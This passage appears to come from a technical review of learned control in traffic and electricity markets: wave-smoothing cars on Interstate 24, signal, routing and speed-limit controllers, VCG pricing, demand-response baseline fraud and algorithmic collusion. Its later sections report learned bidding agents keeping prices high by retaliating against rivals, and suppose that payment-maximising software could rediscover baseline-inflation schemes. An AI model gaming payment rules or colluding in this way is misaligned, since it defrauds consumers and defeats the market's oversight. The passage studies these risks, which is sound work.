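In November 2022, the same line of research continued with a test of 100 cars in ordinary rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes the hierarchical design. A central speed planner combined live traffic data with reports from the cars and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. Software in each car then overrode the cruise control, using the car's existing sensors. The target speeds were only a rough guide because the planner's outside traffic data were about three minutes old and averaged over stretches of half a kilometre or more. The cars did not send messages to each other.

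The clearest road measurement comes from one of the hundred cars, a Toyota RAV4. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes its passage through a single wave on the morning of 16 November, when 276 roadside cameras recorded the cars around it. The variance of speed (the square of the standard deviation) was 19.6 among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 among cars up to 400 metres behind, a fall of 52%. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave passed straight through.

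The effect was smaller than on the ring, since a 52% fall in variance is a 31% fall in standard deviation, compared with 81% in the best ring run. Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car, and over the full 1,400 metres behind it the variance was 5% higher than over the same distance ahead. With one car and one wave, chance could account for part of the difference between front and back. The comparison also does not measure fuel use or travel time.

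Later accounts of the test cover the controllers in more detail than their effect on traffic as a whole. Korbmacher and colleagues report that a learned controller in the fleet improved flow and led to fewer waves, but they give no figure. In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the project, said that the cars "will not eliminate congestion" but that everyone on the road should get a steadier ride and use less fuel.

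### Fuel savings in simulation

The fuel figures come from simulations that replay recorded trips on the same highway. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained controllers by trial and error. In one simulated line of 200 vehicles, controlling 5% of them raised fuel efficiency by 12.67%. That controller set the car's acceleration directly, whereas the learned controller that the team deployed on the road adjusted the speed and gap settings of the car's own cruise control. The 12.67% is therefore not a result for the deployed system, even in simulation.

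In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) tested a similar controller on six recordings, with and without other drivers changing lanes. The table gives the rise in miles per gallon across all vehicles for three of the recordings.

| Recording | 4% controlled, no lane changes | 4%, with lane changes | 10%, no lane changes | 10%, with lane changes |
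|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly free-flowing | 4% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Fifth recording | 17% | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| Many waves | 20% | 15% | 29% | 19% |

Controlled cars bring little benefit when traffic already flows, and lane changes can halve the benefit in congestion. The results also depend on the simulated drivers, whom the researchers made unstable below 18 metres per second so that waves would grow. If real drivers amplify waves less, a controlled car has less of a wave to remove.

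### Who benefits, and who fills the gap

If a leading car repeatedly drives at 10 metres per second for 20 seconds and then stands for 20, it averages 5 metres per second. The car behind it can hold a steady 5, letting the gap grow by 100 metres while the leader moves and closing it while the leader stands. Both cars cover 200 metres in each cycle. The second car gives its passengers a smoother ride and uses less fuel, but they arrive no earlier, and every car behind gets the same smooth ride without having to do anything. The externality is a benefit this time, but a buyer has just as little reason to pay for it.

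In training, Jang and colleagues and Lichtlé and colleagues rewarded low fuel use averaged over the controlled car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it, so the car's own consumption counted for one twenty-fifth of the fuel term. They had to penalise long gaps to the car ahead, because otherwise the surest way to save fuel would be to stop. The software also forced the car to accelerate once the gap exceeded 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever was longer.

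Other drivers soon move into a 100-metre gap in a traffic jam. Each car that does so takes up space that the controlled car needed to absorb the next stop, and puts the controlled car's passengers one place further back. On a lane carrying 1,800 vehicles an hour, this delays them by about two seconds per car, which is trivial but may not feel so to them. A close cut-in could also disengage the controller in the Nashville test. The effect on the road as a whole is mixed. In the simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, gaps reduced the flow of traffic, and flow was best when other drivers filled them. With 4% of cars controlled and lane changes included, the 15% gain in fuel efficiency on the recording with many waves came with a 5% loss of flow.

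Slowing down to open a gap can also start a new wave behind, as a Dutch trial of variable speed limits found. He and colleagues point to a more basic problem with using a single wave-absorbing car. An early analysis concluded that this works only if traffic arrives below the road's capacity, but waves that last for tens of kilometres seem to need heavier traffic than that. They also report that police cars in California swerve across the lanes to slow the traffic behind. This method is crude, but it needs no automation and leaves other drivers no room to cut in.

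### How many cars are needed

Suppose each ordinary car multiplies a disturbance by $g$, and a controlled car multiplies it by $r$, which is less than 1. One controlled car then cancels the growth from $n$ ordinary cars if $r g^n = 1$, or

$$n = \frac{-\ln r}{\ln g}.$$

A controlled car that halves disturbances can offset about 23 ordinary cars if each amplifies them by 3%, so roughly one car in 24 would have to be controlled. If each amplifies them by 10%, the share rises to one in eight. This estimate leaves out that disturbances stop growing once cars are standing still, but it shows why no single percentage fits every road.

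The experiments suggest the lower end. On the ring, one controlled car in 21 was enough. On Interstate 24, the smoothing lasted about 600 metres, or 24 cars if each takes up 25 metres of a congested lane. This also suggests that about 4% of the cars in every lane would need to be controlled, though the estimate rests on one wave. Hayat and colleagues expected the hundred cars to make up only 1–3% of the traffic around them, so long stretches of traffic would have had no controlled car smoothing them.

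The required share of cars that damp disturbances may rise as ordinary cruise control spreads. Gunter and colleagues measured disturbances growing by 23% per car. At that rate, a car that halves them offsets only three others. Making the ordinary systems string stable would remove that growth. Researchers who tested ten commercial cars in Hungary have proposed requiring manufacturers to do this, much as Britain requires chargers to wait a random time before they start.

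## Learned control of routes, speed limits and traffic signals

The wave-smoothing controllers learned among simulated drivers whose behaviour stayed the same throughout training. Learning is harder when the other agents are learning too. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents this way while they act in the same environment.

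A car may learn that a bridge is faster than a tunnel because most other cars are using the tunnel. If the others learn the same thing, the bridge fills up and the car's experience is soon out of date. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to train agents in this situation. In independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of its environment. This takes little compute and works with many agents, but it doesn't guarantee that they will settle on good policies. In central training with separate execution, a program with information about the whole system helps evaluate each agent's actions during training. Afterwards, each agent acts only on what it can observe itself.

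Agents that share one score also have trouble telling how much they each contributed to it. Suppose 100 cars share a score, and each car's choice raises or lowers it by 1 at random. Together, the other 99 cars typically move the score by about 10, so a car needs roughly 200 trials of each option before it can detect the effect of its own choice.

### Rewarding an agent for the difference it makes

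A difference reward is the system's score with the agent's action minus the score with a default action. If $G$ is the score, $a_i$ the agent's action, $a_{-i}$ everyone else's actions and $c_i$ the default, the reward is

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

The agent cannot affect the second term, so an action that raises the agent's reward raises the system's score by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from other agents' choices.

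For example, a main road passes through two junctions, West and then East. Each minute, West can let through either 10 cars from the main road, which drive on to East, or 6 cars from a side street, which leave the area. East can let through either the cars West has just sent or 7 cars from its own side street. The score is the number of cars that leave the area, and the default action is to keep every light red.

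| West's green | East's green | Score | Cars through West | West's difference reward | East's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Main | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Main | Side | 7 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Side | Main | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Side | Side | 13 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

If West earned a point for every car it let through, it would always give the main road a green light, even when East's light was red and the cars only joined a queue. The difference reward for giving the main road a green light then is 0, because the score is 7 whether West does so or keeps all its lights red. Giving the side street a green light instead raises the score from 7 to 13, so West's difference reward is 6.

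The two junctions can still fail to reach 13, because a difference reward gives each agent the right incentive but does not coordinate their moves. Suppose West starts on main and East on side. Each would gain by switching if the other stayed put. If both switch at once, the score falls to 6, and if both then switch back, it returns to 7, so they can alternate forever. If only East switches, they reach 10 and stay there, because neither can raise the score by switching alone.

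The road toll described earlier works in a similar way. If the score is minus everyone's total travel time and the default is to stay at home, a driver's difference reward is minus the sum of their own travel time and the delay they cause others. Calculating this reward requires estimating what would have happened under the default action. A simulator can rerun the same minute with that action, which is impossible at a real junction.

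### Max-pressure signal control

Traffic signals can also coordinate through max-pressure control, a fixed rule that needs no training. Each junction compares the queues waiting to cross it with the queues those cars would join next. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to a 1992 method for sending data through radio networks, which traffic researchers adapted about twenty years later.

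Let $x_{lm}$ be the number of cars waiting to go from road $l$ to road $m$, and $r_{mp}$ the share of cars on road $m$ that continue to road $p$. The weight of the movement from $l$ to $m$ is

$$w_{lm} = x_{lm} - \sum_p r_{mp}\,x_{mp}.$$

A phase is a set of movements that have a green light together. Its pressure is the sum of its movements' weights, each multiplied by the number of cars that movement can discharge in one interval. The junction gives green to the phase with the highest pressure, then measures the queues again.

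Suppose 12 cars are waiting on the main road at West. Ahead of them at East, 10 cars are waiting to go straight on and 5 to turn, and 80% of arriving cars go straight on. The queue ahead counts as 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, so the main road's weight is 12 − 9 = 3. Six cars are waiting on the side street with no queue ahead of them, so its weight is 6. If a green light can let through 20 cars from the main road or 15 from the side street, the pressures are 3 × 20 = 60 and 6 × 15 = 90, so the side street goes first even though its queue is half as long.

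The rule works because it shortens long queues without creating new ones. Moving a car from a queue of $x$ to a queue of $y$ changes the sum of the squared queues by $-2(x-y)+2$, so the sum falls fastest when the difference is large. Let $|X(t)|^2$ be that sum at time $t$. The traffic engineer Pravin Varaiya proved in 2013 that if some schedule could serve the demand with a little capacity to spare, then under max-pressure

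$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|X(t+1)|^2 - |X(t)|^2 \mid X(t)\,\right] \le k - \varepsilon\,|X(t)|$$

for some positive constants $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Long queues therefore tend to shrink, and the long-run average of $|X|$ is at most $k/\varepsilon$. Each junction needs only nearby queues, turning shares and discharge rates, with no forecast of demand. No other method can keep queues bounded at a demand where max-pressure fails, except possibly at the exact limit of capacity.

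The proof assumes that arrivals are random but steady on average, that the share of cars making each turn is known and fixed, and that each turn has its own queue. It also assumes that cars reach the next queue immediately and that queues take up no space. On a real street, a full road can block the junction behind it, and every change of lights wastes a few seconds. Later versions of the rule have proofs that account for limited road space or switching time. The original rule can also leave a few cars on a quiet side street waiting a long time. Versions with a fixed order of phases prevent this but usually cause more delay overall.

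A bounded queue can still be long, so the guarantee does not make max-pressure the best rule for travel time. In one simulation that Al Asif and colleagues review, using a version of max-pressure at eight well-chosen junctions cut total travel time by 10.4%, compared with 8.2% when all 33 junctions in the network used it.

Field trials have been small. At a junction in Jerusalem, a version of the rule based on travel times cut them by about 4% compared with fixed timings. At seven junctions in India and Indonesia, a related method reduced delay by 12–30% on the approaches that improved most, but it did not account for the queues ahead, which are a central part of the rule.

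### Learned signals compared with max-pressure

Recent comparisons of learned signals with max-pressure come from simulations, and neither approach consistently performs better. For a single junction, *LightSim* (2026) reports scores of −5.2 for a learned controller, −13.9 for fixed timings and −24.6 for max-pressure, where values nearer zero are better. Max-pressure could change the lights after only five seconds, so it probably spent too much time switching. *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) found that an improved pressure rule, without any training, came close to or beat some learned methods on small networks.

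Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?*, compared max-pressure with a controller trained separately for each of four small networks. The trained controller had shorter average waits at one junction (4.2 seconds against 6.0) and on a grid of four (0.4 against 0.9). The two methods tied at another junction, and max-pressure did better on a network of three junctions in Cologne (1.0 second against 1.6). The researchers also tested language models without traffic training. GPT-6 Luna Decisions had the shortest wait of any method at one junction, 0.45 seconds, but averaged 63 seconds on the Cologne network. Its performance also depended on the format of the traffic data. At one junction, its average wait was 409 seconds with raw lane data and 4.4 seconds when the same kind of data was grouped by phase.

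Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*. They simulated crashes and other blockages on a regular grid and on a network of 21 junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, and compared max-pressure with five learned policies and a planner that uses a learned model of traffic. The table shows average travel times in seconds, including any wait to enter the network.

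| Controller | Grid, all incidents | Grid, severe incident | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 304 | 349 | 333 |
| Max-pressure | 188 | 282 | 310 |
| IDQN (learned) | 250 | 573 | 308 |
| MPLight (learned) | 177 | 233 | 340 |
| IPPO (learned) | 199 | 341 | 323 |
| FMA2C (learned) | 228 | 277 | 313 |
| CoSLight (learned) | 207 | 265 | 477 |
| Planner with learned traffic model | 154 | 208 | 233 |

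In each network, only one learned policy beat max-pressure on average, and it was a different one each time. IDQN was the best of the five in three of the grid's milder scenarios but the worst in the severe one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found a similar weakness in a learned controller at a single junction. The controller cut delay by 11–31% compared with well-tuned signals that respond to waiting cars, but did worse when traffic differed greatly from its training data.

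The planner did best because it predicts how queues will respond to different choices of lights, rather than choosing directly from what it observes. Junctions take turns revising their plans, and the planner keeps the revised plans only if it predicts they will do no worse. This avoids the problem of West and East switching at the same time. The planner also had better measurements, because it could count cars queuing beyond the short lanes at the stop line. When max-pressure was given the same counts in Ingolstadt, its average fell from 310 seconds to 268, which closed more than half of its gap with the planner.

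Learned policies also lack max-pressure's guarantee. Al Asif and colleagues point out that the proof does not cover a policy rewarded for reducing pressure, because the policy can still choose a different phase from the one max-pressure would. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) keeps the guarantee by limiting what is learned. Its controller combines two versions of max-pressure, one based on queues and the other on travel times, and learns only how much weight to give each. Zhu and Tan prove that, whatever weights it learns, queues stay bounded for any demand the network can serve with capacity to spare. In a simulation of 45 junctions in Qinzhou, China, delay was 15.6% lower than with the queue version alone and 8.6% lower than with the travel-time version. It was also about 7% lower than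 with the best fixed weights, so most of the improvement over the travel-time version came from adapting the weights to local conditions rather than from combining the two rules.

### Learned routing in the URB benchmark

Routing is a harder problem because hundreds of cars may compete for the same roads. Akman and colleagues built URB, a benchmark with traffic networks from 29 real places, and tested four learning algorithms on three of them: St. Arnoult and Provins in France, and Ingolstadt in Germany. The simulations had between 222 and 1,035 drivers. Simulated human drivers first spent 200 days learning which routes were fastest for them. The researchers then replaced 40% of them with automated cars, which trained for 6,000 days while the remaining humans kept to the habits they had learned. The researchers measured the result over a final 100 days.

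Two of the algorithms, IQL and IPPO, use independent learning, and the researchers rewarded each car for reducing its own travel time. The other two, MAPPO and QMIX, use central training, with a reward for reducing the fleet's average travel time. The table gives the automated cars' average trip time in minutes, from the best of three runs.

| How the automated cars chose routes | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
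|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers human, for comparison | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| IQL | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| IPPO | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| MAPPO | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
| QMIX | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |
| Fastest route on empty roads | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| Random route | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |

Only QMIX beat the human drivers, by about two seconds per trip in two of three runs on the smallest network. In Provins it did worse than choosing routes at random. A simple rule, which always takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads, beat all four algorithms on every network and the human drivers on two. Training QMIX for 20,000 days instead of 6,000 did not help much. When automated cars replaced every driver in St. Arnoult, the simple rule still did at least as well as any of the algorithms.

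QMIX saved its own cars a little time in St. Arnoult but made traffic slower overall. The remaining human drivers' trips rose from 3.15 minutes to 3.25, which raised the average for all cars to 3.20. The simple rule saved its own cars more time, enough to keep the overall average at 3.15 minutes even though human drivers' trips also rose to 3.25.

Neither reward counted the travel time of everyone on the road, so the algorithms were not trained to avoid this. The results therefore do not show whether learning can bring traffic closer to the system optimum, only that the algorithms often failed at the narrower goals they were given. Independent learners had little to gain, because experienced drivers were probably already close to a user equilibrium, where no car can save time by changing route alone. But the simple rule's results in the two French towns show that a fleet could save time there,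 and most of the algorithms did not achieve those savings.

Training on real roads would also be impractical. Six thousand daily commutes would take more than 16 years, and while QMIX was learning in St. Arnoult, its cars took an average of 1.4 minutes longer per trip than before. A fleet would have to learn in simulation and then use the finished policy on real streets. Interstate 24, the site of the hundred-car test, already has a learned control system built this way.

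### Speed limits on Interstate 24

On part of the highway, electronic signs lower the speed limit as drivers approach slow traffic. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a learned policy began setting these limits on 8 March 2024. The policy controls the signs on 67 gantries, the structures that hold them over the road, along 17 miles in both directions. The paper calls this the first field deployment of multi-agent reinforcement learning for variable speed limits.

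Every 30 seconds, each gantry's controller chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. It receives the speed and density of traffic at its own sensor and at the next one upstream, which drivers pass first, as well as the limit that the next controller downstream has just chosen. The controllers decide in order, starting at the downstream end, so a low limit at the back of a traffic jam can lead to gradually lower limits for the drivers approaching it.

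All 67 controllers use the same policy. The researchers trained it with eight agents on a simulated seven-mile stretch, using MAPPO, one of the algorithms that performed poorly in URB. The reward penalised high limits in congestion, and encouraged both limits that step down smoothly towards a jam and high limits when traffic allowed them. The researchers assumed only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although these drivers also slow the cars behind them. They then tested the policy in simulation with 34 controllers, and on live traffic data before it controlled any signs.

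The policy cannot choose just any limit. US rules allow the limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next as traffic slows, so the software removes every choice that would break this rule before the policy picks one. If the next gantry downstream has chosen 30, for example, only 30 and 40 remain available. Three overrides then correct the policy's choice where necessary:

- If the policy picks 30, or picks 70 in dense traffic, the software moves the limit closer to the actual speed of traffic.
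- No sign may exceed the local maximum, which is 55 or 65 mph on some stretches.
- If a single sign shows a higher limit than both its neighbours, the software lowers it to the higher of the two. For example, 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

The control centre's software checks the speed limits again before they appear on the road. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping posted limits close to actual traffic speeds makes them easy to explain to drivers but rules out some methods of breaking up stop-and-go waves.

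In its first six months, the system made 34 million decisions and affected about 28 million trips. The researchers report that the policy's choices stood without an override up to 98% of the time. That figure leaves out the gantries with lower maximum limits, where the software often had to correct a choice of 70 mph. With those gantries included, the figure was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Overrides were more common in rush hour, when the signs matter most. Even without the lower-limit gantries, the policy's rush-hour choices stood 93% of the time westbound and 87% eastbound. None of these figures counts the choices that the software removed in advance, so they don't show how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule.

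The best evidence for the learned policy is a comparison with the rule-based program it replaced. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the researchers ran the old program on the same sensor data without letting it control the signs. The learned policy showed a 30 mph sign to 88.6% of drivers who were about to slow below that speed, while the old program would have shown it to 74.4%. False warnings were about 1.6% for both. The learned policy responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the old program. The control centre's reports came more than nine minutes after the congestion began, and some staff started using the signs to detect incidents.

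The policy based its warnings on averages from roadside radar. Judged by the same radar data, it seemed to give the right warning 98% of the time, almost ten percentage points more than detailed camera data showed. Using the camera data to choose the warnings would have raised the lower figure to 94%.

### What the fall in crashes can show

Zhang and colleagues also report that the speed-limit system reduced crashes by 26%. They compared the year before variable limits began on 20 June 2023 with the year after. They counted the system as active when a sign showed a limit below its maximum, and used old traffic data to estimate when it would have been active in the earlier year.

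| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| System inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% seems to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise, which assumes that crashes would otherwise have risen equally in both conditions. The total number of crashes barely changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. The fall while the system was active was about 31 crashes in a year, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier crash, fell by too much to attribute to chance so easily.

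Neither result shows that the learned policy is safer than the old program. The old program ran the signs for more than eight months of the second year, and the learned policy for less than four. The analysis combines the two periods, so its results concern variable speed limits in general. Such limits can work without learning. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes after variable limits were introduced. A before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in driving or enforcement. To measure what learning adds, the highway's operators could alternate between the two programs each week and compare the crashes.

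### Why speed limits were easier to learn than routes

The highway controllers have an easier task than the cars in URB. A controller has at most five options, and its sensors show most of what it needs to choose well. A car's travel time depends on the choices of hundreds of other cars, including ones that leave later. URB's automated cars chose in order and could see the routes of cars that had already left, but this was not enough to solve the problem.

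Copying one policy to 67 gantries is also safer than sending every car down the same road, because a good warning at one gantry does not make the next warning worse, whereas a fast road slows down as more cars choose it. Checks are also easier to write for speed limits than for routes. Software can reject a drop of 20 mph by comparing two signs, but a route is usually bad only because too many other cars have chosen it.

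The tests of the two systems also differed. The highway policy had to give better warnings than a simple program, and the researchers did not report whether it shortened trips. URB's cars had to beat the travel times of drivers who had spent 200 days finding good routes. Neither experiment changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. URB lets researchers reward cars for reducing everyone's travel time, which would at least test whether learned routing fails even with that goal.

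## False reports, collusion and compromised agents

Sensors can count the cars queuing at a traffic signal, but they can't measure how urgently a driver needs to charge, so a charging station has to rely on what drivers report. If the most urgent driver goes first and there is no fee or penalty for claiming urgency, every driver gains by claiming it. The station then does no better than choosing at random, and any driver who honestly reports a less urgent need goes last.

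### One charging slot, two drivers

Making drivers pay for a slot can give them a reason to be honest about how much they value it. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only slot available this evening, which is worth £5 to Ana and £3 to Ben. In a second-price auction, each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the slot but pays the other's bid. If both bid what the slot is worth to them, Ana wins, pays £3 and gains £2.

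Neither driver can do better by lying. Any bid above £3 gives Ana the same slot at the same price, and a lower bid loses it. Ben can win only by bidding more than £5, and he would then pay £5 for something worth £3 to him. In general, if the slot is worth $v$ to a driver and the highest rival bid is $b$, the driver gains $v - b$ by winning. A truthful bid wins when that gain is positive and loses when it is negative, so it is the best bid whatever the others do. If winners paid their own bids, Ana would try to guess Ben's bid and offer slightly more, and a wrong guess could give Ben the slot.

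### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule extends this to any number of agents and any set of outcomes. Each agent $j$ reports its value $v_j(x)$ for every outcome $x$. The coordinator chooses the outcome $x^*$ with the highest total and charges agent $i$

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x^*).$$

The first term is the most the others could have had without agent $i$, and the second is what they get with it. The payment is therefore the loss that agent $i$ causes the others, known as its externality. After paying, the agent is left with everyone's total value minus the first term, which its own report cannot change. As with the difference reward for traffic signals, the agent does best when the true total is highest, so it has no reason to mislead the coordinator.

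Suppose a charger has two free hours. A van needs both and values them at £6 in total, while Ana and Ben each want one hour for their cars, which Ana values at £5 and Ben at £4. Ana and Ben get the hours because their combined value of £9 is more than the van's £6. Each then pays the amount of value the other users lose because he or she takes part. Ana pays £2, because the van would get £6 of value without her and the others get only Ben's £4 with her. By the same rule, Ben pays £6 − £5 = £1.

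The rule can fail when agents work together. Suppose an hour is really worth £2 to Ana and £1 to Ben, so the van should charge. If both claim £6, they take both hours and pay nothing, because either could leave without changing the others' best total of £6. Neither could gain by lying alone. A single driver who registered two cars under different names could do the same, so a station using this rule has to check identities.

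The money also has to go to someone outside the group of bidders, because sharing it among them can reward false bids. If the station in the first example shared Ana's £3 equally between the drivers, Ben could raise his share from £1.50 to £2 by bidding £4. When there are sellers as well as buyers, VCG can run at a loss. If Ana values some electricity at £5 and a neighbour can supply it for £3, VCG charges Ana £3 and pays the neighbour £5, so someone else has to cover the £2 difference.

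Repeating the auction creates more difficulties. A station that learns on Monday that Ana would pay £5 can set a minimum price of £4.90 on Tuesday, which gives her a reason to hide how much she would pay. Drivers who meet every evening can also take turns bidding nothing.

The coordinator has to find the best outcome with everyone present, and again with each participant left out in turn. Forty yes-or-no requests already allow more than a trillion combinations. Approximate methods are faster, but an agent may then gain from a false report that leads the method to a better answer.

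### Payment for reductions that never happened

VCG gives drivers a reason to be honest about what a slot is worth to them, but it does not verify facts. Payments for using less electricity depend on what the customer would have used otherwise, which no meter records. Grid operators estimate this baseline from past consumption and pay for the difference between it and actual use.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates American wholesale electricity markets, describes in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) how a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, inflated its baseline. The mill used about 95 MW and usually generated almost all of it on site. During the five days in July 2007 when New England's grid operator set the baseline, the mill cut its own generation by 30–40 MW and bought replacement electricity for $120,000. It then resumed normal generation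 and offered a reduction every working day. The baseline stayed inflated as long as the operator accepted the offers.

This continued for more than six months. FERC's investigators concluded that consumers paid $3.3 million for reductions that never occurred. The mill admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to return the $2.8 million it had received and pay a $10 million penalty, but FERC accepted about $3 million in total because the mill was bankrupt.

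A much larger case involved Linde, which separates gases from air at a plant in Indiana. Under a programme meant to reduce demand, the regional grid operator, MISO, paid Linde for using less electricity than a baseline. MISO calculated the baseline from certain days in the previous 45, normally leaving out days on which it had accepted an offer to reduce demand. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Linde worked out that seven days of heavy use would set its baseline for the next 38. It then ran the plant at a lower level that it had already planned, and collected payment for the difference. From 2020 it also used extra electricity by running some equipment solely to raise the baseline, and released the gases into the air.

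Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, and the utility that handled its offers agreed to return $7.7 million. Both accepted the facts without admitting or denying a violation. People planned these schemes, but software that learns by trial and error to maximise payments could find a similar scheme without anyone proposing it.

Testing participants helps only partly. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (2025) describes new standard procedures for showing that a customer can reduce demand. The tests do not show that the customer would otherwise have used more, which was the problem at both plants. Operators can also compare a customer with similar ones, limit how old the days in a baseline can be, and look for heavy use just before a run of offers. They also need to check who has enrolled. In 2024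 FERC penalised a company called Ketchup Caddy for registering customers without their knowledge.

The amounts have since grown. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million it earned from energy savings FERC considers fictitious. The company denies wrongdoing, according to E&E News' *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*.

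### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also distort a market without reporting anything false. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which legally influenced prices by timing maintenance. Economists use the term tacit collusion when several sellers keep prices high together without an agreement.

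One way generators can keep prices high is by retaliating against a rival that undercuts them. Suppose two generators each earn £10,000 a day at a high price and £6,000 at a competitive one, and a generator that undercuts the other earns £15,000 for one day. If the other then keeps the price low for two days, the generator that undercut gains £5,000 on the first day and loses £8,000 over the next two. Programs that store past prices can learn from experience that undercutting reduces their earnings.

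Programs can also reach high prices by mistake. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) cites experiments in which programs with too little memory to retaliate still reached high prices, because of errors in their estimates of what each price would earn. For example, a program might try a low price while its rival's price is also low, earn little, and rarely try it again. Once both charge a high price, undercutting would be profitable, but neither program's old estimate reflects this. The paper also notes that competition law relies heavily on evidence of overt communication, and there is none in these cases.

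### Simulated electricity markets

High prices do not prove collusion, because a generator may also be able to charge more when power lines cannot bring in enough electricity from its competitors. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to separate these two causes. They trained four simulated generators on a small network through 100,000 rounds of bidding in each of 18 combinations of demand, costs and line limits. The generators did not communicate when bidding, but the training method could use information about all of them, which real competitors would not normally share.

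Prices were furthest above the competitive level when line limits applied. In three of these cases, the researchers forced one generator to take the largest immediate profit. In the two cases with low demand, rivals lowered their bids, which reduced that generator's profit, and then raised them again. This response disappeared when the researchers retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit, but bids did not consistently fall, so the line limits probably explain part of the high prices in these two cases. In the third case, with medium demand, rivals did not retaliate, and the researchers attribute the high prices to the network alone.

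The researchers chose the cases they found most suspicious, so two out of three is not an estimate of how common collusion is. The remedy still depends on the cause of the high price. More line capacity would help where the network is the cause, but it may not stop programs that have learned to retaliate.

Another experiment is harder to interpret as collusion. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated ten buyers and ten sellers, all running GPT-5-mini, trading household electricity for 100 rounds. The grid paid 10 cents per kWh and charged 20, so any price in between benefited both sides. The market price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and had not settled by the end. Under a simple trial-and-error program, the price settled at about 16.5 cents.

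Supply equalled demand in this market, so 18 cents is an equilibrium price as well as 15 cents. If everyone bids and asks 18 cents, a buyer who bids less or a seller who asks more only loses the trade. The researchers treat 15 cents as the only equilibrium and conclude that sellers exploited the buyers' wish to avoid the grid's higher price. The sellers ended up with about four-fifths of the gains from trade, which may be unfair to buyers, but this could have happened without the sellers acting together.

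### Batteries with the same bidding software

In Australia's electricity market, large batteries offer electricity for every five-minute interval. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, linked 42 of these batteries to the providers of their bidding software. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran about two-thirds of these batteries' combined capacity.

Batteries with the same software tended to bid alike, which could simply mean they used the same forecasts. In July 2025 the market operator began publishing more data on how much energy batteries had stored. Their bids then followed scarcity more closely but also became more synchronised. Among batteries with the same software in the same region, the correlation in the timing of revised bids rose from 0.22 to 0.35.

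To look for more than shared forecasts, Eschenbaum searched for profitable sales that batteries did not make. Suppose an extra sale would change its owner's profit by $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ and the profits of other owners with the same software by $\Delta_{\text{others}}$. Turning it down makes sense if

$$\Delta_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{others}} \le 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight given to the others' profits. If the sale would earn its owner $100 but cost the others $150 by lowering the price, refusing it makes sense only when $\lambda$ is at least 2/3. An owner who cared only about their own profit would have a $\lambda$ of 0.

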